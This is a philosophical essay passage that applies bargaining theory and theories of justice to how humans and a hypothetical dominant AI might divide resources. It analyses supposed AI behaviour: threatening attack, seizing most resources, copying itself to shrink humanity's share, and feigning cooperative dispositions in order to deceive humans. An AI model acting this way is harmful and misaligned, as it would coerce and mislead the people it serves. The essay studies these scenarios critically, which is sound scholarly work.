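Equal title needs a separate defence. Some divisions leave everyone at least as well off as equal division would. Thomson avoids calling them "individually rational" because the term would suggest that people are entitled to equal shares, which he says may not be a legitimate assumption. That assumption is more plausible for sunlight in orbit, which nobody has collected yet, than for land that people already own and live on.

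### When the parties already own or produce something

If the parties already own property, theorists can replace the equal-division minimum with an *endowment lower bound*, under which nobody ends up worse off than with what they originally owned. This resembles individual rationality, except that each party's minimum depends on what it owns rather than what it could take. If humans owned all the land and energy, they would keep a payoff of 100, however much the AI could seize.

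The no-envy test can also apply to trades. A set of trades is *envy-free* if nobody, starting from their own property, would rather have made someone else's trade. Suppose that humans own a tenth of each good and the AI owns the rest. In a competitive market, a unit of energy would cost four times as much as a unit of land, because the AI values energy four times as highly and still holds some of both goods after trading. Humans could sell their tenth of the energy for another 40% of the land, which would give them half the land and raise their payoff from 10 to 35. The AI's payoff would stay at 90.

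Humans do better here than they would by bargaining from the same starting point. With a disagreement point of 10 and 90, the Nash solution gives them 22.5. But the market result assumes that the AI treats prices as fixed, and a single AI that controlled nine-tenths of the supply would have a strong incentive to demand a better price. Thomson describes a stronger test, due to Schmeidler and Vind, which requires that nobody would gain by making any combination of the trades that others made, or by repeating their own. Market trades pass this test, and under weak conditions no other trades do. The Nash trade fails because the AI would prefer to make it twice.

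Fair trade doesn't correct an unfair starting point. After the market trade, humans have land worth 35 to them, but they value the AI's holdings at 65. A fair starting point doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Thomson reports that a market trade can turn an envy-free division into one with envy, even with only two people. He concludes that theorists can't choose standards for initial holdings, trades and final shares independently. Equal division followed by market trade is one of the few combinations in which all three standards are compatible.

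These criteria take ownership as given. If an AI seized nine-tenths of the goods and the arbitrator then accepted them as its property, the seizure would influence the result just as a threat does in bargaining. Someone has to decide which holdings are legitimate before applying the criteria.

Production raises another difficulty, because the parties may contribute very different amounts of work. Suppose the AI can produce 10 units of goods in an hour but values an hour for its own projects at 9 units. Humans can produce 1 unit in an hour and value an hour off at 2. Efficiency requires the AI to work while humans rest. The AI would envy the humans unless it got at least 9.5 of the 10 units, but humans would envy the AI if it got more than 6, even though it has no free hour, so no efficient division is envy-free. Pazner and Schmeidler proved in 1974 that this can happen even with simple preferences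 and technology.

Varian suggested adjusting the comparison for productivity, so that humans envy the AI only if they would want its share after doing enough work to match its output. Matching it would take them ten hours, so they couldn't complain even if the AI kept all 10 units. Thomson notes that critics object to letting people keep the whole benefit of innate ability, which they did nothing to earn.

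Another approach is to divide everyone's working time equally along with the goods. Each party would own half of the AI's hour, which is worth 10 units on the market, and half of the humans' hour, which is worth 1, giving each a budget of 5.5 units. Humans would buy back their free time and have 4.5 units left to spend on goods. The AI would work the full hour for 5.5 units, although the hour was worth 9 to it. People who regard AI as a tool might think it modest for humans to own half of the AI's labour, since the owner of a tool owns everything it makes. If the AI has interests of its own, the arrangement looks more like forced labour.

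### Which facts about the goods matter

The economist John Roemer objected in 1986 that bargaining theorists look only at utilities and leave out facts that a theory of justice needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a prize that can't be divided. If either party would win $1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend tossing a coin. They recommend the same if one party would win $1 and the other $10, because both solutions are scale invariant.

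Suppose humans and the AI both want the last working power station, and neither could seize it. Humans need it to run hospitals, and the AI would use it to finish a calculation a day earlier. Both solutions give each party a 50% chance of getting it. An arbitrator who knew what the electricity was for would probably not give them equal chances.

Adding such facts makes it harder to derive a single answer. *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of Roemer's 1996 book on distributive justice, reports his conclusion that no small set of clear, appealing axioms leads to just one solution once a theory distinguishes food that people need from food that is merely nice to eat. The uniqueness of Nash's solution, one of its main attractions, depends partly on ignoring what the parties are dividing.

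Roemer was also sceptical of the main alternative, equalising resources. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986), he proves that under certain axioms, the only way to equalise resources is to equalise utilities. To support one of the axioms, he imagines two people, Andrea and Bob, who get different amounts of utility from corn because their endorphin levels differ. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, the person with fewer of them should get more corn. If everything that affects utility is treated this way, equalising resources becomes the same as equalising welfare.

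The theorem would have large consequences for a division with an AI. If the AI needed four times as many units as humans to reach the same level of welfare, equalising welfare would give it 80 of 100 units and humans 20. The bargaining solutions gave the same split in the original example, but the AI would now get 80 units because it is hard to satisfy rather than because it is strong.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agrees with Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory but rejects this argument. The axiom requires two problems to have the same solution whenever their effects on utility are the same, even if they involve different goods and no hidden resource. Scanlon says the natural reason to accept it is a belief that only utility matters, which a supporter of equal resources already denies. He gives the example of someone whose religion lowers their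 utility by making them feel guilty. It would be odd to compensate them for a belief they hold because they think it is true.

Scanlon instead proposes choosing which resources count by appealing to interests, such as food, shelter and education, that people share despite their different tastes. Anyone who thinks the list is unfair has to name a further interest and argue that the list neglects it, and a strong preference alone isn't enough.

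A shared list of interests works better among humans than between humans and an AI. Both might have an interest in energy and in not being destroyed, but an AI doesn't need food, and humans may find its goals hard to understand. Envy-freeness avoids this problem because each party judges the shares by its own preferences, but it gives no special weight to need. If humans needed 60 of the 100 units to feed everyone, a 50–50 split would still be envy-free. Scanlon's argument is a good reason to treat need separately, even if no shared list covers everything the AI wants.

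### Who counts as a claimant?

So far, humans together have counted as one claimant and the AI as another. But proportionality and envy-freeness apply to any number of claimants, and that number can affect the division as much as a threat can.

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion running instances of the AI. If every human and every instance had an equal claim, humans would be entitled to about 9.1 of 100 units. In the example with land and energy, a market with equal incomes per head would let humans trade their energy for land and end up with 45% of the land, which they value at 31.8 units.

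The AI could reduce that share by making more copies of itself. If there were 152 billion instances, humans would have 5% of all income and could buy a quarter of the land, for a payoff of 17.5, while the AI instances would together get 95. These are the same payoffs as when the AI could seize 90 by force, so a party with enough computing power could get the results of a threat without making one. Yet no individual would envy any other, because everyone would have the same budget.

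Counting humans and AI as two claimants prevents this but is hard to justify as a general rule. It would give humans half of everything whether there were 8 billion of them or eight. It would also give the AI an incentive to split into ten groups with slightly different goals and claim ten shares, which would again leave humans with 9%.

A more principled approach counts separate interests. Ten people need ten dinners, but ten copies of an AI that all want to finish the same project may only add workers to it. On this view, 80 billion copies with one goal might count as a single claimant, while 80 billion AIs with separate lives and goals might each have a claim. If AIs had no interests that mattered morally, humans would be the only claimants and would be entitled to all 100 units. The fair human share therefore depends on whether AI instances have interests of their own, which is unsettled.

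According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *solidarity* principles in the theory of fair allocation require everyone to gain or lose together when the population changes. If more claimants arrive and the resources stay the same, everyone already present should share the loss. However, Thomson states the principle for changes that nobody in particular is responsible for, and an AI that copies itself is responsible for the copies. Humans could reasonably insist that the AI support the copies out of its existing share, so that copying itself wouldn't reduce what humans get.

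The same rule would apply to humans, whose population also grows through their own choices. Both sides would have to agree on a starting date and each side's share at that date. An AI that expected such a rule would have a reason to make as many copies of itself as it could before then.

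## What should count as the outcome if no agreement is reached?

If humans and a dominant AI failed to agree, they might live apart, carry out threats, fight over resources or keep talking. Each possibility gives a different disagreement point and so a different division. In the examples below, humans get from 5 to 65 of the same 100 units. Much of the dispute over whether bargaining theory suits humans and AI is about which of these outcomes to use as the disagreement point.

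Philosophers who derive moral or political rules from an imagined agreement face the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on this tradition, contractarianism, says the "state of nature" in social contract theory serves as what bargaining theorists call the no agreement position.

### Separate lives

Suppose humans would have 30 units if the AI didn't exist, the AI would have 50 if humans didn't exist, and together they could have 100. If these baselines are the disagreement point, the Nash solution splits the surplus of 20 equally, giving humans 40 and the AI 60. The AI gets more because it can produce more by itself, and its ability to harm humans doesn't affect the division.

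The baseline is harder to measure than the example suggests. Humans built the AI, so in a world without humans it would have nothing. A disagreement point of 30 units for humans and 0 for the AI would give humans 65 units and the AI 35. Mohseni avoids this result by asking what an existing AI could produce without human help, rather than whether it would have existed without humans. The human baseline also depends on the date chosen. If humans had 30 units when the AI arrived but would later have had 40 without it, using the later figure as their baseline raises their share of the agreement from 40 units to 45.

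A more serious problem is that both parties might use the same resources. Humans alone might farm land that an AI alone would cover with solar panels. If humans alone would have 60 units and the AI alone would have 70, no division of 100 units gives both that much. The figures of 30 and 50 make sense only if the parties' needs don't overlap much.

Even a well-defined baseline may not describe what would happen if talks failed. Humans and the AI would still share a planet, and the AI might have better options than leaving humans alone. Mohseni uses the baseline to test whether humans gain from the relationship, but doesn't claim that this baseline is the right standard for judging a division.

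### Threats that each side chooses

Now suppose the AI could reduce humans to 0 units by attacking them, but would lose 5 units itself. If it attacked whenever talks failed, the disagreement point would be 0 for humans and 45 for the AI. The surplus would be 55, and the Nash solution would give humans 27.5 units and the AI 72.5. Humans would accept a peaceful, efficient deal that leaves them with less than the 30 units they would have had if the AI had never existed.

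The AI gains 12.5 units by threatening an attack that never happens. This is half the difference between the 30 units humans would lose in the attack and the 5 the AI would lose. Nash analysed such cases in 1953 with a two-stage game. Each party first announces what it will do if talks fail, and must keep to it. They then play the simultaneous-demand game that Nash used to support his solution, and carry out their threats if the demands are incompatible. Since that game leads to the Nash solution for whatever disagreement point the threats create, each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final division.

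Humans can make threats too. Suppose they could sabotage chip factories and data cables, which would reduce their own resources by 5 units and the AI's by 15. If the AI attacked as well, humans would end up with nothing and the AI with 30. The table shows the human share of the final agreement for each pair of threats.

| | AI would live apart | AI would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans would live apart | 40 | 27.5 |
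| Humans would sabotage | 45 | 35 |

Humans do better by threatening sabotage, and the AI does better by threatening to attack, whatever the other side threatens. Both therefore make these threats and agree on 35 units for humans and 65 for the AI. Every unit that one party gains from a better threat comes from the other, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game even though the agreement benefits both. Nash proved that his threat game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

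The *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value, reaches this division more directly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any game between two parties into a team game, in which both want the same thing, and a zero-sum game, in which one party's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome gives humans *X* and the AI *Y*, the split is

(X, Y) = ((X + Y) ÷ 2, (X + Y) ÷ 2) + ((X − Y) ÷ 2, (Y − X) ÷ 2).

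The coco value adds the best result of the team game to the result of the zero-sum game when both parties play it as well as they can. Here the team game is worth 50 to each, half of the 100 units they can have together. In the zero-sum game, sabotage meets attack, which leaves humans with 0 and the AI with 30. Half the difference is 15, so humans get 50 − 15 = 35 and the AI gets 50 + 15 = 65. (This assumes that neither could improve its relative position by making some cooperative move while the other was hostile.)

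Kalai and Kalai point out that when the parties can compensate each other with money, the coco value agrees with the solutions that Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed between 1953 and 1960. Switching from Nash's rule to one of the others therefore wouldn't change the result. The solutions may differ if payments are worth different amounts to the two parties, as they would be if humans needed the first few units for food.

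In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai note that the earlier theorists first let the parties play the game without cooperating, then applied a bargaining solution to the result. The theorists' axioms covered only the second step. Symmetry, for example, ensures that the parties share the surplus evenly, but it doesn't limit the threats that determine how large the surplus is.

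In the online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor also describes the coco value as the outcome of a contest between fallback strategies. Diffractor looks for a solution that depends less on threats, and considers the problem open.

The AI's threat to attack is also weak, because if talks failed it would get 50 units by living apart and only 45 by attacking, so it would prefer not to attack. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, stress that Nash's results require conditional commitments, which a party can't revise when the time comes to carry them out. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can make such a commitment. If the AI couldn't make one, humans could ignore the threat, and the division would return to 40 and 60.

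An AI might find commitment easier than people do. It could, for example, hand control of its weapons to a simple program and let humans inspect the code. But it would have to convince humans that it couldn't switch the program off, which may be hard if it can defeat everyone else's safeguards.

### Seizure as a way of leaving the talks

An AI that could seize 90 units and leave humans with nothing wouldn't need to commit to carrying out that threat, because seizure would benefit it. With a disagreement point of 0 for humans and 90 for the AI, the bargaining solutions gave humans 5 units and the AI 95. That calculation treats seizure as the starting point for negotiation. Seizure may instead be an *outside option*, which the AI can take only by ending the talks for good.

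The difference appears in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling. One party makes an offer. The other accepts it or, after a delay, makes a counteroffer, and they continue until someone accepts. Each party prefers a given deal today to the same deal tomorrow.

Suppose two parties take turns proposing how to divide 100 units. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, and neither party gets anything while talks continue. Let *x* be the amount a party can keep when it makes the offer. The other party could refuse, make the next offer and keep *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now, so the first offer must leave it 0.9*x*. Since the shares add up to 100, *x* is about 52.6, and the other party accepts about 47.4. As the rounds get shorter and each delay reduces the deal's value by less, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches 50–50.

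Now suppose the AI can leave and seize 90 units after refusing an offer. Humans then offer it exactly 90, because it would leave if offered less and can't get more by refusing. When the AI makes the offer, humans accept 9 units, since waiting a round to get 10 is worth no more to them. With very short rounds, humans get 10 units and the AI gets 90.

The AI would like 95 but can't credibly insist on it. It could threaten to leave unless humans gave up another 5 units, but leaving would get it only the 90 it already had on offer. The threat guarantees the AI 90 but gives it no claim on the 10 units that seizure would destroy.

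An outside option worth less than a party would get from talks has no effect. If seizure were worth 40 units, an AI expecting 50 from talks wouldn't leave, and humans would know it. The table compares the two ways of modelling seizure, assuming humans get nothing after it.

| Value of seizure to the AI | Human share if seizure is an outside option | Human share if seizure is the disagreement point |
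|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argues that economists often mistakenly use outside options as the disagreement point, and it reports laboratory evidence for the outside-option prediction. Correcting this mistake doubles the human share when an AI could seize more than half of the resources, but if the AI could seize 90 of 100 units, the human share only rises from 5 units to 10.

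The right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied one version of the haggling model in which the parties dislike delay and another in which they fear that talks will break down. Both versions lead to a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, but their disagreement points differ. When the parties dislike delay, the disagreement point is each party's payoff while talks continue. In a strike, for example, it is the income the workers and the firm each have until the strike ends. When the parties fear a breakdown that neither would choose, the disagreement point is each party's payoff after the breakdown.

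Humans and an AI might face both. Suppose they are equally impatient, get nothing during talks and risk an accidental war that would leave the AI with 90 units and humans with none. According to the formula that Binmore and colleagues give in their 1989 survey, the AI's disagreement payoff is

90 × λ ÷ (λ + ρ),

where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the rate at which the parties discount the future. If the two rates are equal, the AI's disagreement payoff is 45 and the Nash solution would give it 72.5. It can get 90 by leaving, so it gets 90. The risk of accidental war helps the AI only if λ is more than eight times ρ. Its share then rises above 90 and approaches 95 as the risk comes to dominate.

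The AI's conduct during the talks also matters. If the parties lived apart while negotiating, humans with 30 units and the AI with 50, the AI could expect 60 from the talks and would ignore any opportunity to seize less than that. If it took over land and power stations while negotiating, seizure would become part of the disagreement point. Humans therefore have good reason to ask for a freeze on the AI's expansion before discussing anything else.

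Small changes in the procedure can also alter the result. In the face-to-face version, a party has to hear an offer before leaving, so the other party has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied markets in which traders make deals quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. He found several equilibria, including some in which the other side believes a "final offer" and some in which it doesn't. An AI that could act within seconds of a refusal might be more like the telephone trader, and humans who believed its final offer could end up with less than 10 units.

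Patience is also an advantage in haggling, even without any threat of seizure. If humans discounted the future at 4% a year and the AI at 1%, humans would get 20 of the 100 units and the AI 80. If each round of talks instead reduced each party's payoff by a fixed amount, the party with the smaller reduction would get everything or nearly everything, however small the difference. An AI that doesn't age and can run on stored energy could win most of the surplus by being able to wait.

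With more than two parties, subgroups can have outside options of their own. In the solution that Ray and Vohra (2024) derive from axioms, what a subgroup could get by itself limits the possible agreements but doesn't shift the point from which everyone measures gains. Suppose the AI, the chip owners and the rest of humanity are dividing 100 units, and each would get nothing without an agreement. Equal shares would give each 33.3 units. If the AI and the chip owners could get 60 by themselves, the shares would stay equal, since those two already get 66.7 together. If they could get 80, they would take 40 each and leave everyone else 20.

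### Starting from the result of conflict

James Buchanan, an economist who studied how people might agree on laws, started his account of such agreements from what conflict would produce. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he imagines two people on an island without law. Each spends some effort on producing goods, some on defending them and some on taking the other's. Eventually neither can do better by changing how they divide their effort. Buchanan calls the result the *natural distribution*, a term he takes from the economist Winston Bush.

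Nobody has property rights at this point, but each person knows roughly what they will end up with and can bargain from there. Both would gain by putting less effort into attack and defence, so Buchanan expects their first agreement to be a form of disarmament.

Suppose that conflict between humans and the AI would leave humans with 5 units and the AI with 55. Living apart in peace would give them 30 and 50, so conflict wastes 20 units but leaves the AI 5 better off. If conflict counts as the outcome without agreement, the Nash solution divides the 100 units they could have together into 25 for humans and 75 for the AI. The AI doesn't need to commit to raiding humans, as it would to the costly attack in Nash's threat game, because it would choose to raid them anyway.

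Buchanan argues that people would agree to let each other keep what they produce only if everyone preferred this to the natural distribution, and here the AI doesn't. If the parties could agree only to leave each other alone, humans would have to give the AI at least 5 of their 30 units to make peace worthwhile for it, and they would be willing to give as many as 25. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, quotes a passage in which Buchanan accepts that such one-sided transfers may have to come before any agreement on property.

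Buchanan says that if the inequality is large enough, the first contract may resemble slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong and keep slightly more than they need to survive. He includes this case to make his explanation general. He wanted to show how law could arise among unequal, self-interested people, and the natural distribution is a more realistic starting point for that process than separate lives.

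It is a much less attractive standard for judging the resulting terms. *Exchanges with and without the sword*, an article on Buchanan's treatment of slavery, argues that his position implied that abolition required the slaveowners' consent. The article proposes adding a right of exit to distinguish exchanges made under threat from those made without one. If humans could leave and live on their 30 units, they would refuse a deal worth 25. If exit is treated as an outside option, they would get 30 units and the AI 70. But a right of exit would require someone to stop the AI from following them.

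### Excluding gains from harm

The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejected both the natural distribution and Nash's threats. In *Morals by Agreement*, he argues that the starting point must exclude all "bettering oneself through worsening the situation of others". He calls this the *proviso*, after John Locke's requirement that people who claim land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the proviso, a party may worsen someone else's situation only if it has no other way to avoid worsening its own.

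Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier judges whether one party worsens another's situation by comparing that situation with what the other could expect in the first party's absence. Failing to help someone doesn't count as worsening their situation. The AI may therefore refuse to trade with humans, but it may not raise its payoff from 50 to 55 by reducing theirs from 30 to 5. It also may not threaten a costly attack to get better terms.

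This brings the starting point back to 30 and 50. Gauthier then divides the gains to make the smallest one as large as possible, measuring each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could claim. With two parties, this matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each party could claim at most 20 units of surplus and gets half, so humans have 40 and the AI has 60.

Gauthier's proviso may protect less than it appears to. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, considers a scarce good that falls from the sky onto two people. Gauthier would let each keep what falls on them. Torek replies that if one of them didn't exist, that person's portion would land on the ground, where the other could collect it. Taking that portion therefore leaves the taker no better off than if the other person didn't exist, so the proviso doesn't forbid it.

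The same argument applies to sunlight, ore and uncultivated land, since an AI that took them would have had them anyway in a world without humans. On Torek's reading, the proviso protects crops and power stations, which exist because humans made them, but not the natural resources that went into them. Humans would be equally free to take those resources back. If neither side has a right to them, the stronger side will probably get most of them. An AI with ambitious goals might care more about raw matter and energy than about anything humans have built.

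Gauthier also allows someone to farm land that another person would otherwise have farmed, because the other person's loss is incidental to the farmer's gain. An AI could crowd humans out of the best sites in the same way. Torek argues that the displaced person may then take enough of the produce to make up the loss, without paying for it. This permission would help humans only if they could take anything from the AI.

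### Why would a party able to coerce accept Gauthier's starting point?

If the AI can improve its terms by coercion, it seems to have no reason to bargain as if it couldn't. Gauthier wanted to answer this objection without assuming that the stronger party cares about fairness. According to Torek, he replies in part that the threat behind Buchanan's bargain is unreal. Once the parties had disarmed, going back to conflict would benefit neither, so the weaker party would have no reason to keep paying tribute. Paying it would also encourage others to use force before they negotiate.

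In the example, whether the threat is real depends on what humans have to offer. An AI that gets 60 units through trade would lose 5 by going back to raiding, so humans could safely refuse to give it more. But if the AI got only the 50 units it could produce alone by keeping the peace, it would gain 5 by raiding, and the threat would be real. The worry about encouraging others matters if there are rival AIs, but it gives a single dominant AI little reason for restraint.

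Gauthier's main reply is about which kind of agent does better. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits it most at each moment, so it breaks an agreement as soon as it would gain by doing so. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when it could gain by cheating, as long as it expects to do better than it would without cooperation. Gauthier thinks people can often tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, so constrained maximisers get benefits from cooperation that straightforward maximisers don't.

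He adds that a rational agent will be disposed to *narrow compliance*, which means keeping only agreements that are nearly fair and that start from a position satisfying the proviso. Humans with this disposition would refuse the deal that gives them 25 units and the AI 75. The AI would then choose a fair agreement, which gives it 60 units, over conflict, which gives it 55.

The argument works in this case only if humans can judge the AI's intentions. Suppose the AI could pretend to be a constrained maximiser, break the agreement later and end up with 80 units. If humans detected the pretence, they would refuse to cooperate and the AI would get 55. The AI does better by being sincere only if humans would detect the pretence more than 80% of the time. An AI that understood people better than they understood it might have a much better chance of deceiving them.

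Gauthier also needs to explain why agents can bind themselves to keep agreements but not to carry out threats. An AI able to give itself a lasting disposition to keep its word could presumably give itself one to punish refusal. Koons (1994) sees defining fairness as essentially a coordination problem and uses this to criticise Gauthier's defence of his starting point. In the example, humans might refuse anything below 40 units while an AI that took the natural distribution as its standard refused anything below 75. They would end up in conflict because each was holding out for what it considered fair. Neither could benefit unless their dispositions matched, and constrained maximisation does not determine which starting point they should settle on.

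The reply fails if humans can't hurt the AI enough by refusing. Gauthier's agreement gives the AI 60 units, so the AI does better by agreeing only if conflict is worth less than 60 to it. An AI that could seize 90 would lose 30 by accepting. Humans could still refuse to comply with unfair terms, but then the AI would have 90 units and they would have nothing.

Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on ideologies, historical accidents and differences in technology. This gives the stronger party a reason for caution if its advantage might pass to someone else. An AI with a large and growing technological lead has less reason for caution, because the difference that supports its terms would last.

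Torek reports that, for Gauthier, rational agents accept the proviso only insofar as they expect to benefit from cooperating. When the AI can do better by seizing resources, it has no such expectation, so the proviso doesn't apply. A critic can still say that the AI ought to leave humans their 30 units, but this requires a moral premise of the kind Gauthier hoped to do without.

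## Can a division that follows power be just?

An AI that could seize 90 of 100 units would probably end up with most of them, but that doesn't settle whether the division would be just. Philosophers first discussed this question using a much smaller dispute. In a 1954 lecture, Richard Braithwaite (1955) described a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist who are neighbours and disturb each other when they play, and he worked out how an arbitrator could divide the evenings between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem.

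Braithwaite gave the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 he gave the pianist. The trumpeter gets more because he minds the noise less. If they failed to agree and both played every night, he would still enjoy himself a little, while the pianist would prefer silence.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, an evening of playing alone is worth 10 to either man and an evening of listening is worth nothing. If both play at once, the evening is worth 4 to the trumpeter and nothing to the pianist. This is the disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree, so taking turns adds 6 to the total for each evening. The Nash solution splits this gain equally, so the trumpeter averages 7 and the pianist 3, which means the trumpeter plays on seven evenings out of ten. Braithwaite's own calculation is more elaborate, but it also gives the pianist fewer evenings because he does worse than the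 trumpeter when both play.

A party's *threat advantage* is what it gains in a bargain because it would suffer less than the other side if talks failed. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He imagined replacing the trumpeter with a drummer who doesn't care whether his neighbour plays. In the simplified version, the drummer would get 10 from every noisy evening, so he would gain nothing from an agreement and would play every night. The pianist would lose all his evenings because he played an instrument that needs quiet.

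A dominant AI that would lose little in a conflict is in a similar position to the drummer.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later book in which Rawls says that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls mentions political power and wealth alongside threat advantage. An AI's advantage over humans would also be partly an accident of history, since it would depend on who had built which computers by what date.

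Rawls excludes threats but still allows unequal shares. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, Fisher and McClennen (2011) follow the political philosopher Brian Barry in reconstructing one of Rawls's arguments in two stages. The argument starts from equality, because nobody deserves the talents they were born with. It then allows a move to unequal shares if everyone gains, and chooses the most equal efficient division that meets this condition.

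Suppose an equal division would give humans and the AI 50 units each, but the two could produce more if the AI controlled more of the machinery. Of the two ways to arrange this, the first would give humans 60 units and the AI 90, and the second would give humans 55 and the AI 200. Both parties would prefer either arrangement to equal shares. The argument supports the first over the second, regardless of what the AI could seize.

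The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered this argument inconsistent. He saw no reason why differences in talent should justify unequal shares later if they are too arbitrary to justify them at the start. Fisher and McClennen reply that it would be irrational to insist on 50 units each when both parties could have more.

This reply is convincing if the extra output requires the AI to hold 90 units. But suppose the AI could produce the same 150 units with an equal split of 75 each, but refuses unless it gets 90. Humans would then get 60 because the AI threatened to withhold its work, so its threat advantage would affect the division at the second stage of the argument instead of the first.

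### Justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality

Barry's *Theories of Justice* contrasts two accounts of justice. In the first, called *justice as mutual advantage*, justice arises because everyone benefits from limits on the pursuit of self-interest. In the second, called *justice as impartiality*, just terms are those that people could reasonably accept if nobody could turn bargaining power into an advantage.

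According to the mutual-advantage account, a division can follow power and still be just. Rules of justice restrain people, so each person needs a reason to follow them, and on this account self-interest is the only reason a theorist can assume everyone has. The rules must therefore leave each party better off than it would be without them. How well off a party would be without rules depends partly on its power. An AI that could seize 90 units would be better off only with rules that let it have more than 90, so under this account a rule giving humans 50 units can't be a rule of justice between humans and this AI.

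Both sides can accept the factual claim about what the AI could get without rules, but they disagree about the earlier premises. Someone who thinks justice is impartial can deny that just rules must benefit everyone who follows them, since a person may have to return a lost wallet even if keeping it would be safe and profitable.

Impartialists argue that a party can't justify its share by pointing to its threat advantage. The trumpeter can explain why the pianist would be wise to give in, but minding noise less doesn't mean the trumpeter ought to have more evenings. In the clearer case of ransom, paying leaves both the family and the kidnapper better off than refusing would, and might even split the gain equally between them. Hardly anyone would call the payment fair, because the family agreed only to avoid something the kidnapper had no right to do.

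An arbitrator who took threats into account would also defeat much of the purpose of arbitration. If the award always matched what the stronger party could have got by bargaining, the parties would save some time and conflict but learn nothing about what each ought to have. An impartial arbitrator could consider who needs the goods and who made them, which Roemer accused bargaining theorists of ignoring.

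Defenders of mutual advantage have a good answer to the ransom example. Almost everyone does better in a society that bans kidnapping, including most people who might be tempted to try it, because they or their families could also be victims. A mutually advantageous rule can therefore forbid the threat before any kidnapper can use it. Gauthier tries to build this kind of restriction into the bargain with a baseline that excludes gains from making others worse off.

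Whether a division that follows power can be just depends on the strong having something to fear from the weak or from one another. A kidnapper has relatives whom someone else could kidnap, so even he benefits from a general ban on kidnapping. A dominant AI might have nothing comparable to lose, in which case it wouldn't benefit from a general ban on seizing resources.

### Hume's weaker creatures

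The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He says we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no property. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) discusses this passage.

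Hume thought justice existed because it was useful. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) lists the conditions that Hume thought made it useful. Goods must be scarce but not desperately so, people must be selfish but not completely, and their power must be roughly equal. If the strong can take whatever they like without inconvenience, they gain nothing from rules against taking it. The weak then keep their possessions only as long as the strong allow it.

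Hume gave animals as a real example. He also wrote that European settlers had been "tempted to imagine" themselves similarly superior to the native peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even humanity. Sugden finds it hard to see how Hume could show that the settlers were unjust as well as inhumane. Replying that the settlers were mistaken about their superiority, because the native peoples could in fact resist, makes the injustice depend on the victims' ability to fight back. On that view, if the settlers had been better armed, the same treatment would have been less unjust, or not unjust at all.

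According to Zagorac, Barry remarked that humans could be the weaker party if they met a species with advanced technology. Barry thought that, on Hume's theory, justice would then lapse immediately, even among humans. The claim about justice among humans seems too strong. People could still help and rob one another, so they would still benefit from property rules, at least if the stronger species left them something to own.

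Humans facing a dominant AI might not be quite as weak as Hume's creatures. If a conflict would destroy 10 of the 100 units, the AI has some reason to agree to a division, and justice can exist between the two under a theory of mutual advantage. The following table assumes that the AI would get everything that survived a conflict and, for the impartial division, that humans and the AI have equal claims to the goods.

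| What a conflict would destroy | Human share under mutual advantage, using the Nash solution | Human share under impartiality with equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 units | 50 | 50 |
| 10 units | 5 | 50 |
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 50 |
| Nothing | No claim of justice | 50 |

On the mutual-advantage account, the just human share would shrink as the AI's weapons or factories improved, even if no one did anything wrong. Humans who could destroy just one unit could still bargain, but from a weak position. If they could destroy nothing and had nothing else to offer, the AI could take everything without treating them unjustly.

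Hume still thought the strong should be gentle, and Sugden argues that this duty needn't be any weaker than a duty of justice. A father's obligation to look after his children is as strict as an obligation to repay a debt. In Hume's time, British law also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local taxes. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that produce them. People care for children and the poor out of sympathy, while respect for property begins with self-interest.

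This difference matters a great deal if humans are the weaker side. In Hume's example the strong are humans, so the weak creatures can appeal to human sympathy. In *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals* (a modernised edition of the book that contains the example), Hume describes the feeling behind moral judgements as one that nature has made universal in humans. An AI might have learned a similar feeling from people, or its developers might have given it goals with the same effect, but Hume's theory doesn't imply that it would have either. Humans could still judge a ruthless AI to be cruel, but their disapproval wouldn't restrain it.

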